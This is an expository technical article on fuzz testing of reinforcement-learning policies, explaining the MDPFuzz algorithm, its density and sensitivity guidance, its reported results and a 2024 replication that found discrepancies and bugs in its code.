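# Fuzzing reinforcement-learning policies with novelty and density guidance

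## How a trained policy is fuzzed

Fuzzing is a form of automated software testing in which one program, the fuzzer, generates many inputs, runs another program on each, and records the inputs that make it misbehave. Since 2021, researchers have applied it to policies, which are models trained by reinforcement learning. A policy chooses an action at each step based on what it observes. It might drive a car or walk a robot over rough ground. The test input is usually a starting situation. The fuzzer alters the situation a little, lets the policy act until the run ends, and checks whether the car crashed or the robot fell. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) presented the first general system of this kind.

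A policy that does well on average can still fail in rare situations that nobody can list in advance. Testing it from random starting situations will reveal some of these failures. Guided fuzzing tries to find them sooner by keeping the starting situations that lead to new states and altering those further.

### States, actions and the Markov property

BipedalWalker is a simulated robot with two legs. At each time step, its controller receives the *state*, which consists of 24 numbers: the tilt and speed of the body, the positions and speeds of the joints, whether each leg touches the ground, and ten distance readings from a laser rangefinder. The controller then outputs the *action*, four numbers between −1 and 1 that set the motor speeds of the two hips and two knees. The simulator moves the robot and returns a *reward*. Under the rules in Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* (Gymnasium is a standard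 library of such tasks), the robot earns points for moving forward, 300 or more by the far end of the terrain. It loses a small number of points for using motor torque and 100 points if it falls.

The *policy* is the function from state to action, here a neural network. An *episode* is one run from a starting situation, the *initial state*, to an end, and the list of states along the way is the *state sequence*. A set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a rule for how one state follows another together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. The word "Markov" refers to a restriction on that last rule:

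$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots, s_0, a_0) = \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. If the walker leans forward at a certain speed with one foot on the ground, the same motor command gives it the same chances of falling, however it came to be leaning. (Strictly, this holds for the simulator's full state and only roughly for the 24 numbers, since ground beyond the rangefinder's reach also affects what comes next. Authors in this field mostly call the observation "the state" and move on.)

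The property is easiest to check by hand in MountainCar, a toy task in which a weak car must get out of a valley. The rule in Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* is

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}$$

where $x$ is position, $v$ is velocity and the action $a$ is 0 (accelerate left), 1 (coast) or 2 (accelerate right). A car at rest at −0.5 that accelerates right has a velocity of about 0.0008 one step later, whether it has only just started or has been rocking back and forth for a hundred steps.

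Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, distinguish feed-forward networks, which use only the current state, from recurrent networks, which retain information about the past. If a policy has no memory and always picks the same action in the same state, and the simulator has no randomness, the initial state determines the entire episode. A tester can then replay a failure from its initial state alone. Some simulators do have randomness, however. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, point out that the driving simulator CARLA randomly chooses which way vehicles turn at an intersection, and that they know of no way to control this fully. The same initial state may therefore lead to a collision in one run but not in another.

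### From code coverage to the states visited

*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, traces the fuzzing of ordinary programs to a 1990 experiment in which Miller and colleagues fed random bytes to UNIX command-line utilities, and about a third of the utilities crashed or hung. Modern fuzzers instead keep a *pool* of inputs, called *seeds*. They pick a seed, *mutate* it (flip some bits, insert a few bytes) and run the program on the result. If the mutated input executes code that no earlier input reached, for instance by taking the other branch of an if-statement, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. Later mutations start from that seed, so the fuzzer can get through a series of checks that random bytes would almost never pass all at once. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, has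 found and reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016.

However, code coverage provides almost no information about how a neural network behaves. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that a network is essentially a series of matrix multiplications with simple functions in between, and the branches in its code depend mostly on the sizes of the matrices and hardly at all on the numbers inside them. A driving network runs the same lines of code on an empty road as it does when a truck pulls out in front, so inputs after the first add little coverage.

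Other researchers had tried counting neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that have been active on at least one test input. It rises far too quickly. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result in which 25 randomly chosen images of handwritten digits brought a digit classifier to nearly 100% coverage. Their own method stores the network's internal activations for each input and keeps a new input only if its activations lie more than a set distance from the nearest ones already stored. This requires access to the network's internals and judges one input at a time. For policies, Pang and colleagues object that a state sequence can be of any length and that its states depend on one another, which neuron-by-neuron counts ignore. They also want to test commercial models whose internals the tester cannot see.

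The tester can always record the sequence of states the policy visits, so the fuzzer measures novelty in that sequence rather than in the code. A starting state counts as interesting if it sends the walker through postures and terrain that did not appear in earlier episodes.

Replacing code coverage with the novelty of state sequences weakens the link between novelty and bugs that ordinary fuzzing relies on. A bug in a line of code cannot appear until that line runs, so a fuzzer has to cover new code to find the bugs in it. New state sequences have no such necessary connection to failures. A car can drive in endlessly different ways and arrive safely every time, and with continuous states nearly every episode is new in some trivial sense. Whether novelty in the states visited leads to failures is an empirical question.

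### The shared loop

Details vary between systems, but most of them run some version of the following.

1. **Sample initial states.** Draw a batch of legitimate starting situations at random, run the policy from each, and put them in the pool with their total rewards and any other measurements.
2. **Pick a seed** from the pool, either evenly or with a preference for seeds that look promising.
3. **Mutate it.** Make a small random change and stay within the limits of what the environment permits.
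4. **Run the episode** from the mutated start, up to a fixed number of steps, and record the state sequence and the total reward.
5. **Apply the oracle**, the rule that decides whether the episode was a failure. If it was, save the start in the list of failures.
6. **Decide whether to keep the input.** If it meets the retention rule, add it to the pool. Then return to step 2 until the time or the number of tests runs out.

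Random testing, the obvious baseline, draws a fresh start each time and skips steps 2, 3 and 6. Most of the new ideas in this field concern step 6. One rule keeps a mutated start if it earned less reward than its seed, on the theory that a policy doing worse is nearer to failing. Another keeps it if it produced a novel state sequence. In Pang and colleagues' version, a start that has already failed goes on the list but not into the pool, so the fuzzer does not mutate it again.

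The oracle in step 5 checks for outcomes such as collisions, not for decisions that merely look odd. Earlier tests of neural networks often counted an inconsistent output as an error. Pang and colleagues tried that idea on a driving policy by forcing the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames, over 1,000 runs of 100 frames each. Forcing the steering in one frame per run caused no collisions. Forcing it in a tenth of the frames caused collisions in 2.3% of runs, and forcing it in half of them caused collisions in only 11.5%. The policy can correct its steering at every step, and it usually recovers.

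### Changing the start, or changing what the policy sees

An older way to make a policy fail is to falsify its observations while it acts. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) did this to policies that play Atari games. The attack took the gradient of a loss $J$ with respect to the image $x$ and shifted every pixel by $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, the small step that most reduces the network's preference for its chosen action. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a change that is lost when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format, the score often fell by half or more. The attack worked best with full access to the network, but perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game also lowered scores.

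Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalize observation attacks in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a nearby false one, $\nu(s)$. The policy acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment transitions from $s$. Their example is a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. An observation attack on the walker would corrupt its rangefinder so that a stump seems lower than it is. A fuzzer that mutates the initial state instead puts a real stump there, which the robot measures correctly.

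The two methods therefore supply different evidence. Observation attacks show how easily a policy can be made to misread its situation, which matters if sensors are noisy or an intruder can reach them. They do not show that the policy would fail when its observations are unaltered. Few people outside the laboratory can edit an agent's observations directly. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) starts from the fact that others who share an agent's environment can change its observations only through their own actions. Pang and colleagues add that a frame altered in the middle of a drive no longer fits the frames around it, so the resulting crash may be one that could not happen on a road. The strength of an attack is also hard to set, because perturbations compound over an episode. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that attacks that are too aggressive can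 make the task impossible.

A failure from a mutated start is harder to dismiss. In one of Pang and colleagues' cases, a car starts at rest, touching nothing. The policy accelerates without turning the wheel, and the car hits a fence five seconds later, with no outside interference after the start.

Mutating only the start state misses some failures. It cannot show how a policy copes with a sensor that drifts or a motor that weakens halfway through an episode, unless the environment already includes such events. It also cannot reach dangerous states that the policy never enters from any permitted start, even if a gust of wind could lead to them. A fuzzing run that finds no failures is no evidence that the policy can resist the attacks of Huang and colleagues.

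### The five environments

Five simulated tasks recur throughout this literature. Pang and colleagues used four of them. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) kept two of those and added MountainCar. The papers often call every failure a "crash", whatever happened.

| Environment | What the fuzzer mutates | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
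| CARLA, as in Pang and colleagues | Starting positions and angles of all 100 vehicles, the tested car included | The tested car hits a vehicle or a building |
| CARLA, as in Kang and colleagues | 63 of the 66 numbers that set the route, the weather, the tested car's state and the other vehicles' positions | A collision, or no arrival within 200 steps |
| ACAS Xu | Starting positions and speeds of two aircraft | The aircraft collide |
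| Cooperative Navigation | Starting positions of three agents | Agents collide with each other |
| BipedalWalker | 15 numbers that describe the terrain | The robot falls (within 300 steps) |
| MountainCar | Starting position of the car | The car has not passed position 0.5 within 200 steps |

**CARLA** is an open-source simulator of city driving with realistic traffic. Pang and colleagues tested policies there that turn camera images into steering and acceleration. A car that never pulls away passes the first oracle in the table as long as it hits nothing, but it fails the second, so failure counts from the two set-ups are not comparable. CARLA is also slow. In 12 hours, Pang and colleagues got through 3,587 mutated starts for one CARLA policy, compared with 530,805 in Cooperative Navigation, so a badly chosen test wastes far more time in CARLA than in any other environment on the list.

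**ACAS Xu** is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises its own aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is clear of conflict. The original system looks up the best advice in a large table of scores computed from an MDP. That table was too big for existing avionics, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes the neural network trained to approximate it. The version that researchers usually test has 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. These networks were not trained by reinforcement learning, but a fuzzer that observes only behavior can still test them. Two aircraft can start so close together and moving so fast that no advice would prevent a collision, and the oracle does not distinguish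 those collisions from the ones a better policy would have avoided.

**Cooperative Navigation**, or Coop Navi, puts three agents on a plane with three landmarks. The agents share a reward that rises as the nearest agent to each landmark gets closer to it, and they have to spread out without colliding. The oracle checks only for collisions, so agents that wander off and never reach a landmark can still pass the test.

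In BipedalWalker, the robot always starts in the same standing pose, so the initial state that the fuzzer mutates is the ground. Pang and colleagues reorder the flat stretches, stairs and stumps. They keep the first 20 frames flat and put a flat stretch between any two hurdles so that an optimal walker could get across.

**MountainCar** is the smallest of the five environments, and its car cannot crash. On the steepest part of the slope, gravity reduces the car's velocity by 0.0025 per step while the engine adds at most 0.001, so the car has to swing back and forth to build speed. Kang and colleagues fix the starting velocity and mutate only the starting position, which reduces the search to a single number.

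## MDPFuzz: keeping starts that lead to low-density state sequences

MDPFuzz disturbs an episode only once, before the policy takes its first action, partly because of the steering experiment described above. Two seconds into one drive, Pang and colleagues forced a car that was going almost straight (a steering value of 0.02) to turn right (0.5), and the policy brought the steering back close to zero within a few frames. Even when they forced half of the steering decisions to an extreme, only 11.5% of runs ended in a collision. Causing a collision this way requires forcing so many decisions that the driving becomes absurd and the policy is hardly to blame.

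Pang and colleagues compare this experiment with the 164 collisions that MDPFuzz found in CARLA by altering only the start. Those collisions came from 3,587 altered starts, a rate of 4.6%. That is between the rates for forcing a tenth of the steering decisions (2.3%) and a quarter of them (6.0%). The advantage of altering only the start is that the policy makes every decision itself, so a collision that a better policy could have avoided is a failure of the tested policy.

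In the published version of the paper, Pang and colleagues count a crash as a failure only if an optimal policy could complete the episode from the same start without crashing. In CARLA, the tested car starts at rest and the simulator keeps the other vehicles from causing crashes, so standing still is always safe. In BipedalWalker, they rely on the flat stretches between hurdles to meet this condition. For ACAS Xu, where checking the condition matters most, they state that a safe course of action exists from every start they used, but they do not describe how they checked.

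### The algorithm

A full run takes 14 hours, two for sampling and twelve for fuzzing.

1. **Sample.** Draw random legitimate starts for two hours. Run the policy from each one, record the total reward $r$ and the state sequence, estimate the start's sensitivity, and compute the density of the sequence. These starts form the initial pool.
2. **Pick a seed.** Choose seed $k$ with probability $E_k / \sum_i E_i$, where $E_k$ is its sensitivity.
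3. **Mutate it.** Add small random noise, such as draws from a standard normal distribution for vehicle positions or small whole numbers for the ground types in BipedalWalker. Check that the result is a legitimate start.
4. **Run the episode** and record the new total reward $r'$ and the state sequence.
5. **Compute the density** $p$ of the new sequence. If $p$ is below a threshold $\tau = 0.01$, update the density model so that it includes the sequence.
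6. **Apply the oracle.** If the episode is a failure, save the start in the list of failures and go back to step 2.
7. **Decide whether to keep the start.** Otherwise, add it to the pool if $r' < r$ or $p < \tau$, and estimate its sensitivity.

The reward test in step 7 compares a start only with the seed it came from. A start that earns 75 when its seed earned 80 enters the pool, even if the pool already holds many starts that earn 40. Its offspring must then earn less than 75 to pass the test. Rewards therefore fall with each generation, ideally until a start makes the policy fail.

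A start that leads the policy to a low-density state sequence stays in the pool even if the policy received more reward than before, because passing the density test is enough on its own. However, density guidance has a limited effect because it does not influence step 2, where the fuzzer picks a novel start often only if that start also has high sensitivity.

### Sensitivity

To estimate the sensitivity of a start $s$, the fuzzer nudges it by a small random amount $\Delta s$, runs the policy again, and compares the total rewards:

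$$E(s) = \frac{|r - r_\Delta|}{\lVert \Delta s \rVert_2}$$

Suppose a seed earns a reward of 80, and a nudge of length 0.5 lowers that to 60. Its sensitivity is 20/0.5 = 40. If the same size nudge lowers another seed's reward from 80 to 79, that seed's sensitivity is 2. The fuzzer picks the first seed twenty times as often as the second.

This makes sense if failures carry a large penalty. A fall in BipedalWalker reduces the reward by 100 points, so a start from which the robot walks safely but falls after a tiny change to the ground has a very high sensitivity. Mutating that start again is a good way to find a fall. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a small change that sharply raises the reward counts just as much as one that lowers it. This is also reasonable, since the original start then has a much lower reward than a start close to it.

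The estimate is crude because it depends on one nudge in one random direction. A start on the edge of failure gets a low score if the nudge happens to point away from the edge, and if that score is zero, the fuzzer never picks the start. In CARLA, where vehicles turn at random at intersections, the reward can also change between two runs from the same start. Dividing that change by a small $\lVert \Delta s \rVert_2$ makes simulator noise look like sensitivity.

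It also takes time, because every start that enters the pool requires at least one extra episode. The pseudocode runs two because it also repeats the episode from the original start.

### The density of a state sequence

The density $p$ is meant to be high for sequences like those the fuzzer has already seen and low for new ones. The joint density of any sequence of $M$ states is the density of the initial state times the density of each later state given everything before it:

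$$p(s_0, \dots, s_{M-1}) = p(s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{M-1} p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, \dots, s_0)$$

By the Markov property, each factor reduces to $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1})$. A conditional density is a joint density divided by the density of the condition, which gives the formula that MDPFuzz uses:

$$p(s_0, \dots, s_{M-1}) = p(s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{M-1} \frac{p(s_{t-1}, s_t)}{p(s_{t-1})}$$

In Pang and colleagues' CARLA setting, each state has 17 numbers and each sequence has 100 states, so estimating the density of a sequence directly would involve 1,700 dimensions. The formula needs only a density over single states (17 dimensions) and another over pairs of successive states (34 dimensions). It also works for sequences of any length. DynPCA, a method from earlier work on software fuzzing, compresses each input to a few coordinates and measures distances between those. Pang and colleagues rejected it partly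 because it requires all inputs to have the same length.

Take a sequence of three states. Suppose the density of the initial state is 0.3 and the conditional densities of the two steps that follow are 0.5 and 0.05. Then

$$p = 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.0075$$

This density is below 0.01, so the fuzzer keeps the start whatever reward the policy earned. If the last step had been as common as the one before it, the density would have been 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, and the fuzzer would have kept the start only if the policy had earned a lower reward. One unusual step is enough for the fuzzer to keep a start, even if both states it connects are common. For example, a walking robot is often upright and often bent forward, but rarely goes from one to the other in a single time step.

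The fixed threshold becomes hard to interpret for longer sequences. A sequence of 100 states has 99 conditional densities. If the initial state has density 0.3 and every conditional density is 0.98, the product is about 0.041 and the sequence counts as familiar. Lowering every conditional density to 0.95 reduces the product to about 0.0019, and the sequence counts as novel. Density estimates in 34 dimensions are not accurate enough to distinguish 0.95 from 0.98 reliably.

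The result also depends on the units. Unlike a probability, a density can be greater than 1, and its value depends on the scale of measurement. Measuring a car's position along one axis in centimeters instead of meters divides the density of each state by 100. Over a sequence of 100 states, that divides $p$ by $10^{200}$. Pang and colleagues used $\tau = 0.01$ for all five models, although the models' states have different dimensions and their episodes run from 100 to 300 steps.

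### Two mixtures and a running update

An obvious way to measure novelty is to store every state sequence and compute the distance from a new one to each of them. When Pang and colleagues timed this in CARLA, it took 5.3 seconds per new sequence with 100 sequences stored, 54 seconds with 1,000 and 157 seconds with 3,000. MDPFuzz's density calculation took 0.25 seconds in every case.

The comparison probably overstates how slow the distance method is. The method spent about 0.05 seconds on each stored sequence, but a computer can find the Euclidean distance between two lists of 1,700 numbers in a few millionths of a second. The tested version must have done something more elaborate, such as comparing every state in one sequence with every state in the other, or else the code was slow. The method's running time does still grow with the number of stored sequences.

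MDPFuzz stores no sequences for this purpose. It summarizes them in two *Gaussian mixture models*. A Gaussian mixture describes a density as a weighted sum of $K$ bell-shaped components:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Component $k$ has a center $\mu_k$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ that gives its width and orientation, and a weight $\phi_k$. The weights add up to 1. One mixture describes single states and the other describes pairs, each with $K = 10$ components. Pang and colleagues justify using mixtures on the grounds that they can approximate any smooth density. This requires enough components, and ten is not many for data in 34 dimensions. They call ten the best compromise between accuracy and computation but report no results for other values.

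The usual way to fit such a mixture is expectation-maximization, or EM. For each data point, EM computes how likely each component is to have produced it. It then refits every component to the data, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the fit settles. It needs all the data each time, so refitting after every new sequence would bring back the growing cost. Pang and colleagues therefore wrote an incremental version, which they call DynEM. For each component it keeps three running averages and updates them with every state $x$ (or pair of states) in a novel sequence:

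$$G_0^k \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,G_0^k + \gamma\, w_k$$
$$G_1^k \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,G_1^k + \gamma\, w_k\, x$$
$$G_2^k \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,G_2^k + \gamma\, w_k\, x x^\top$$

Here $w_k$ measures how strongly component $k$ is associated with $x$, and the step size $\gamma$ is 0.01. The usual formulas then give the component's weight as $G_0^k$, its center as $\mu_k = G_1^k / G_0^k$, and its covariance as $G_2^k / G_0^k - \mu_k \mu_k^\top$. The amount of computation depends on the number of components, the size of a state and the length of the sequence, but not on how many sequences came before.

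Updating the mixtures is meant to stop similar sequences from repeatedly counting as novel. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a new sequence has a density of 0.008. This is below the threshold of 0.01, so the fuzzer keeps the start and updates the mixtures, which raises the sequence's density to 0.048. If a later mutation produces a very similar sequence, its density will also be around 0.048, and the fuzzer will discard the mutated start unless the reward has fallen.

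MDPFuzz's density estimates can require a lot of computation, even though the amount stays constant. In their replication study, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues count $1 + 2M$ density evaluations for a sequence of $M$ states, each using all ten components. How much this matters depends on how long the simulator takes. Of the 12 hours of fuzzing, MDPFuzz's own computations took 0.55 hours for the CARLA policy trained by reinforcement learning and 3.79 hours for BipedalWalker. Pang and colleagues also ran ACAS Xu and Cooperative Navigation in accelerated simulations, where MDPFuzz's computations took 9.15 and 9.87 hours, respectively. The test counts they report for these two environments must come from the accelerated runs, because they amount to one start every 0.27 and 0.08 seconds, respectively.

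In Cooperative Navigation, the overhead left only 2.13 of the 12 hours for running the policy. If most of that overhead comes from the density calculation, a fuzzer without it could run more than five times as many episodes in the same time. Density guidance would then have to raise the hit rate more than fivefold to find as many failures. In CARLA, an increase of about 5% would be enough.

### The weights in the update

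Pang and colleagues based DynEM on the algorithm that Cappé and Moulines (2007), in *Online EM Algorithm for Latent Data Models*, developed for data too large to store. In that algorithm, the weight of component $k$ for a new observation is the probability that this component produced it. For a Gaussian mixture, that is

$$w_k = \frac{\phi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_{j} \phi_j \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

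The denominator makes the weights add up to 1, so every observation has the same total influence. *Online Expectation-Maximisation* (Cappé, 2010) gives the same step, including the denominator, for mixtures of any kind. The pseudocode for DynEM in the preprint of MDPFuzz has only the numerator. The published version omits the update and refers readers to the project's website. The code may well normalize the weights in a step that the pseudocode leaves out.

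A mixture with a single one-dimensional component shows the difference. Suppose its center is 0, its variance and weight are both 1, and a novel state arrives at $x = 5$, where the density is about $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$. With normalization, $w = 1$ because no other component could have produced the state. The center moves to 0.05 and the variance grows to about 1.24. As intended, the update raises the density at 5 to $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$, twelve times its previous value.

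Without normalization, $w$ equals the density, $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$, so the new state contributes practically nothing to any of the three averages. The center and the variance stay the same, the component's weight shrinks by 1%, and the density at 5 *falls* by 1%. The further a state is from everything seen so far, the less it affects the model. Later sequences that pass through the same region would still count as novel, and the fuzzer would keep them.

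High densities cause the opposite problem. A one-dimensional Gaussian component with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a density of about 40 at its center, and 17 independent dimensions of that width give a density of around $10^{27}$. A single state with a weight that large would make everything the running averages had accumulated negligible.

The constant step size also departs from the theory. Cappé and Moulines prove that their algorithm converges if the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum, which requires the steps to shrink over time. Cappé recommends $\gamma_n = 1/n^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.9. With a constant $\gamma = 0.01$, each later update reduces a state's influence by 1%. In the pseudocode, a sequence of 100 states updates the single-state mixture 100 times, which leaves earlier states with 37% of their influence. After three such sequences,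 about 5% is left.

So even with normalized weights, the mixtures would mainly describe the last few novel sequences, whereas Pang and colleagues intended them to describe all the sequences seen so far. A constant step is useful in that it lets an estimate follow drifting data, and a fuzzer's inputs do drift as the pool changes. But the fuzzer can then return to behavior it explored an hour ago and count it as novel again. Another reason the claim that DynEM is asymptotically equivalent to ordinary EM lacks support is that Cappé and Moulines assume independent observations, and successive states of an episode are not independent.

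### What MDPFuzz found

Pang and colleagues tested five models, only three of which came from reinforcement learning. These were a CARLA driving policy that had won the camera-only track of a CARLA competition, three agents trained together for Cooperative Navigation, and a publicly available BipedalWalker policy. A second CARLA policy, first on the CARLA leaderboard at the time, had learned by imitation, copying an expert's driving instead of maximizing a reward. The ACAS Xu networks came from supervised learning.

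The preprint reports one 12-hour run for each model, with 598 failures in total. The published version reports averages over three runs, which add up to 590, although its introduction still gives 598. The last column of the table shows these averages with their standard deviations.

| Model | Steps per episode | Mutated starts | Failures | Hit rate | Average failures over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
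| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 100 | 3,587 | 164 | 4.6% | 161.7 ± 10.4 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 200 | 3,160 | 89 | 2.8% | 88.0 ± 7.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 300 | 6,695 | 129 | 1.9% | 124.0 ± 10.0 |
| ACAS Xu | 100 | 161,628 | 136 | 0.084% | 135.7 ± 12.7 |
| Cooperative Navigation | 100 | 530,805 | 80 | 0.015% | 80.7 ± 4.9 |

The failure counts differ by a factor of two, but the hit rates differ by a factor of 300. One mutated start in 22 led to a collision for the CARLA reinforcement-learning policy, compared with one in about 6,600 in Cooperative Navigation. Pang and colleagues' headline result, at least 80 failures for every model, therefore depends heavily on how fast each simulator runs. If Cooperative Navigation ran at CARLA's speed, 12 hours of fuzzing at this hit rate would probably find no failures.

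The MDPFuzz evaluation does not include a comparison with random testing over the same 12 hours. The closest baseline is the sampling stage, which draws starts at random. In two hours of sampling for the CARLA reinforcement-learning policy, one start led to a collision, and results for the other models were similar. The fuzzing stage ran about 300 starts an hour. Sampling needs an extra episode per start to measure sensitivity, but even at half the fuzzing speed it would have covered about 300 starts in those two hours. One collision in 300 is far below the fuzzing stage's rate of one in 22. The steering experiment also suggests that random starts rarely lead to collisions, since 1,000 of them, each with a single frame of forced steering, produced none.

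So for this policy, the whole loop found failures much more often than fresh random starts would have. Any of its parts could be responsible, because the reward test, the preference for sensitive seeds and the density test all operate at once, and even plain mutation helps if failures lie close together.

The counts may also overstate the variety of the failures. When a mutated start fails, the fuzzer does not add it to the pool but keeps the seed it came from. That seed is close to a failure, so it often has high sensitivity, and the fuzzer picks it repeatedly. The next failure may be nearly the same collision with one car moved by half a meter. Pang and colleagues count every failing start separately, so it is unclear how many distinct weaknesses the 164 collisions represent.

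### The original ablation

Pang and colleagues tested what density guidance contributes by removing it. Their *coverage-free fuzzer* still picks seeds by sensitivity but keeps a mutated start only if the reward has fallen. They ran both versions for 12 hours on each model from the same initial pool. They report that the coverage-free fuzzer found far fewer failures and call this strong evidence that density guidance is useful. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues later found the reverse in most of their tests.

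The reasoning behind the original claim is sensible. A fuzzer that accepts only starts with lower rewards is greedy. It gets stuck once no small mutation of its seeds lowers the reward, even if starts with much lower rewards lie a little further away. Accepting a novel start with a *higher* reward lets the search escape and try another part of the space.

ACAS Xu, the case Pang and colleagues describe in most detail, looks like an example of this. The two versions did about equally well for the first four hours. After that, the coverage-free fuzzer found hardly any new failures and soon stopped because, they say, it had run out of seeds. MDPFuzz found 37 more failures in the remaining eight hours, more than a quarter of its total.

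The published algorithm never removes a seed from the pool and lets each seed be mutated any number of times, so it is hard to see how the fuzzer could run out of seeds. The experiment must have used a rule for retiring seeds that the pseudocode does not include. Because of that rule, the experiment compared a fuzzer that ran for 12 hours with one that ran for not much more than four. The obvious remedy for an empty pool is to draw new random starts and continue, but the experiment did not try this.

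The 37 extra failures may therefore have occurred only because density guidance kept adding starts to the pool. Almost any rule that kept admitting starts might have had the same effect, including one that admitted one in ten at random. A version of MDPFuzz with random admission would have been a better test of whether *novelty* leads to failures. It would also have settled whether the questionable weights in DynEM matter, since a faulty novelty test may do little more than filter starts at random.

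As a second kind of evidence, Pang and colleagues plot the mixtures that each version built for the CARLA reinforcement-learning policy. The mixture from the run with density guidance covers a larger area, and they conclude that the guidance helps the fuzzer reach more of the space of state sequences. This argument is close to circular, because MDPFuzz keeps starts whose state sequences have low density under its mixtures, so one would expect those mixtures to spread out. An independent measure, such as the range of positions and speeds that the car went through, would have been more convincing. A wider spread would still not show whether the additional area contains more failures.

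### Neuron activations in failing episodes

MDPFuzz treats the policy as a black box, but Pang and colleagues had access to the networks and afterwards recorded which neurons were active in episodes from three sources: failing starts that MDPFuzz had found, normal starts, and randomly mutated starts. They projected the activations onto a plane with t-SNE, which places similar high-dimensional points near each other. In all five models, the failing episodes were clearly separate from the rest, while the randomly mutated episodes mostly mixed with the normal ones.

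They take this as a sign that MDPFuzz reaches rarely used parts of a network's internal logic and that unguided mutation hardly ever does. The finding is consistent across very different models, but it supports a weaker conclusion. The MDPFuzz episodes were all failures, whereas almost all the randomly mutated ones, judging by the sampling stage, would have been successes. The plots therefore compare failures with successes rather than guided with unguided search. If random testing ran long enough to collect a hundred failures, those might well fall in the same region as MDPFuzz's.

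Another, simpler explanation for the separation is that a network's activations depend on what it observes, and a car heading for a fence observes different things from a car in its lane. The activations would differ even if the network processed both scenes in the same way. Testing whether the failing episodes involve unusual processing would require comparing them with episodes in which the policy observed nearly the same scene and did not fail. In practice, the cause may not matter as long as the difference appears early enough to act on. Pang and colleagues built a detector of abnormal behavior from these activations, and they also retrained the ACAS Xu networks on the failures.

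## The 2024 replication: does density guidance find more failures?

In 2024, Mazouni and Gotlieb published what they believe was the first replicability study of a method for testing policies. They chose MDPFuzz because other researchers were already building on it and its code did not match the published algorithm. Pang and colleagues answered most of their questions about the mismatches.

The replication first repaired the original code and reran the original ablation, giving each fuzzer the same amount of time. It then reimplemented both fuzzers from the published pseudocode and gave each the same number of tests. A slow fuzzer can lose the equal-time comparison even if its guidance is good. Speed doesn't affect the second comparison, so it shows whether density guidance makes each test more likely to find a failure.

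### What the original code did

The code did not compute the published density formula. It reduced every conditional density above 1 to exactly 1:

$$p = p(s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{M-1} \min\left(1, \frac{p(s_{t-1}, s_t)}{p(s_{t-1})}\right)$$

Mazouni and Gotlieb think this was a deliberate simplification that treats densities as probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The simplification can reverse the fuzzer's decision. For example, a sequence might have 90 conditional densities of 3 and nine of 0.5. Ignoring the initial state, the published formula gives about $1.7 \times 10^{40}$, so the sequence counts as very familiar. The code gives $0.5^9$, or about 0.002, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the sequence counts as novel. The code's answer is arguably better, since nine rare steps are worth noticing no matter how ordinary the rest of the drive was.

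The code also used only part of each novel sequence to update the mixtures. It updated the single-state mixture with the first state and the mixture for pairs with 10% of the states. Pang and colleagues replied that this was a good trade-off between efficiency and accuracy, because the mixtures only need to approximate the correlations between states. They added that the mixtures are not powerful enough to estimate long sequences, which is a large concession because their method estimates the density of sequences of 100 to 300 states.

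The formula divides the density of a pair of states by the density of the earlier state, which gives a conditional density only if both estimates describe the same data. Updating the single-state mixture with first states alone breaks this condition. In CARLA, the tested car always starts at rest, so a mixture built from first states describes stationary cars. It would give a car at full speed a density close to zero, and dividing by that number can produce a very large ratio. The limit of 1 would then reduce the ratio to 1, which would hide the error.

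These two changes were intentional. Mazouni and Gotlieb also found three bugs, two of them in Cooperative Navigation. There, the pool stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The simulator changed that state as the episode ran, so the pool filled with end states, in which the agents had either collided or finished the task. Mutating an end state tends to produce a very short episode. The second bug affected sensitivity. During sampling, the code computed a nudged start but never reset the environment to it. If only the first bug were fixed, both runs would begin from the same state and earn the same reward, so every seed would have a sensitivity of zero and the program would stop with an error.

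The third bug was in BipedalWalker, where someone had commented out the lines that make sure a mutated terrain differs from its seed. About 20% of the mutations changed nothing.

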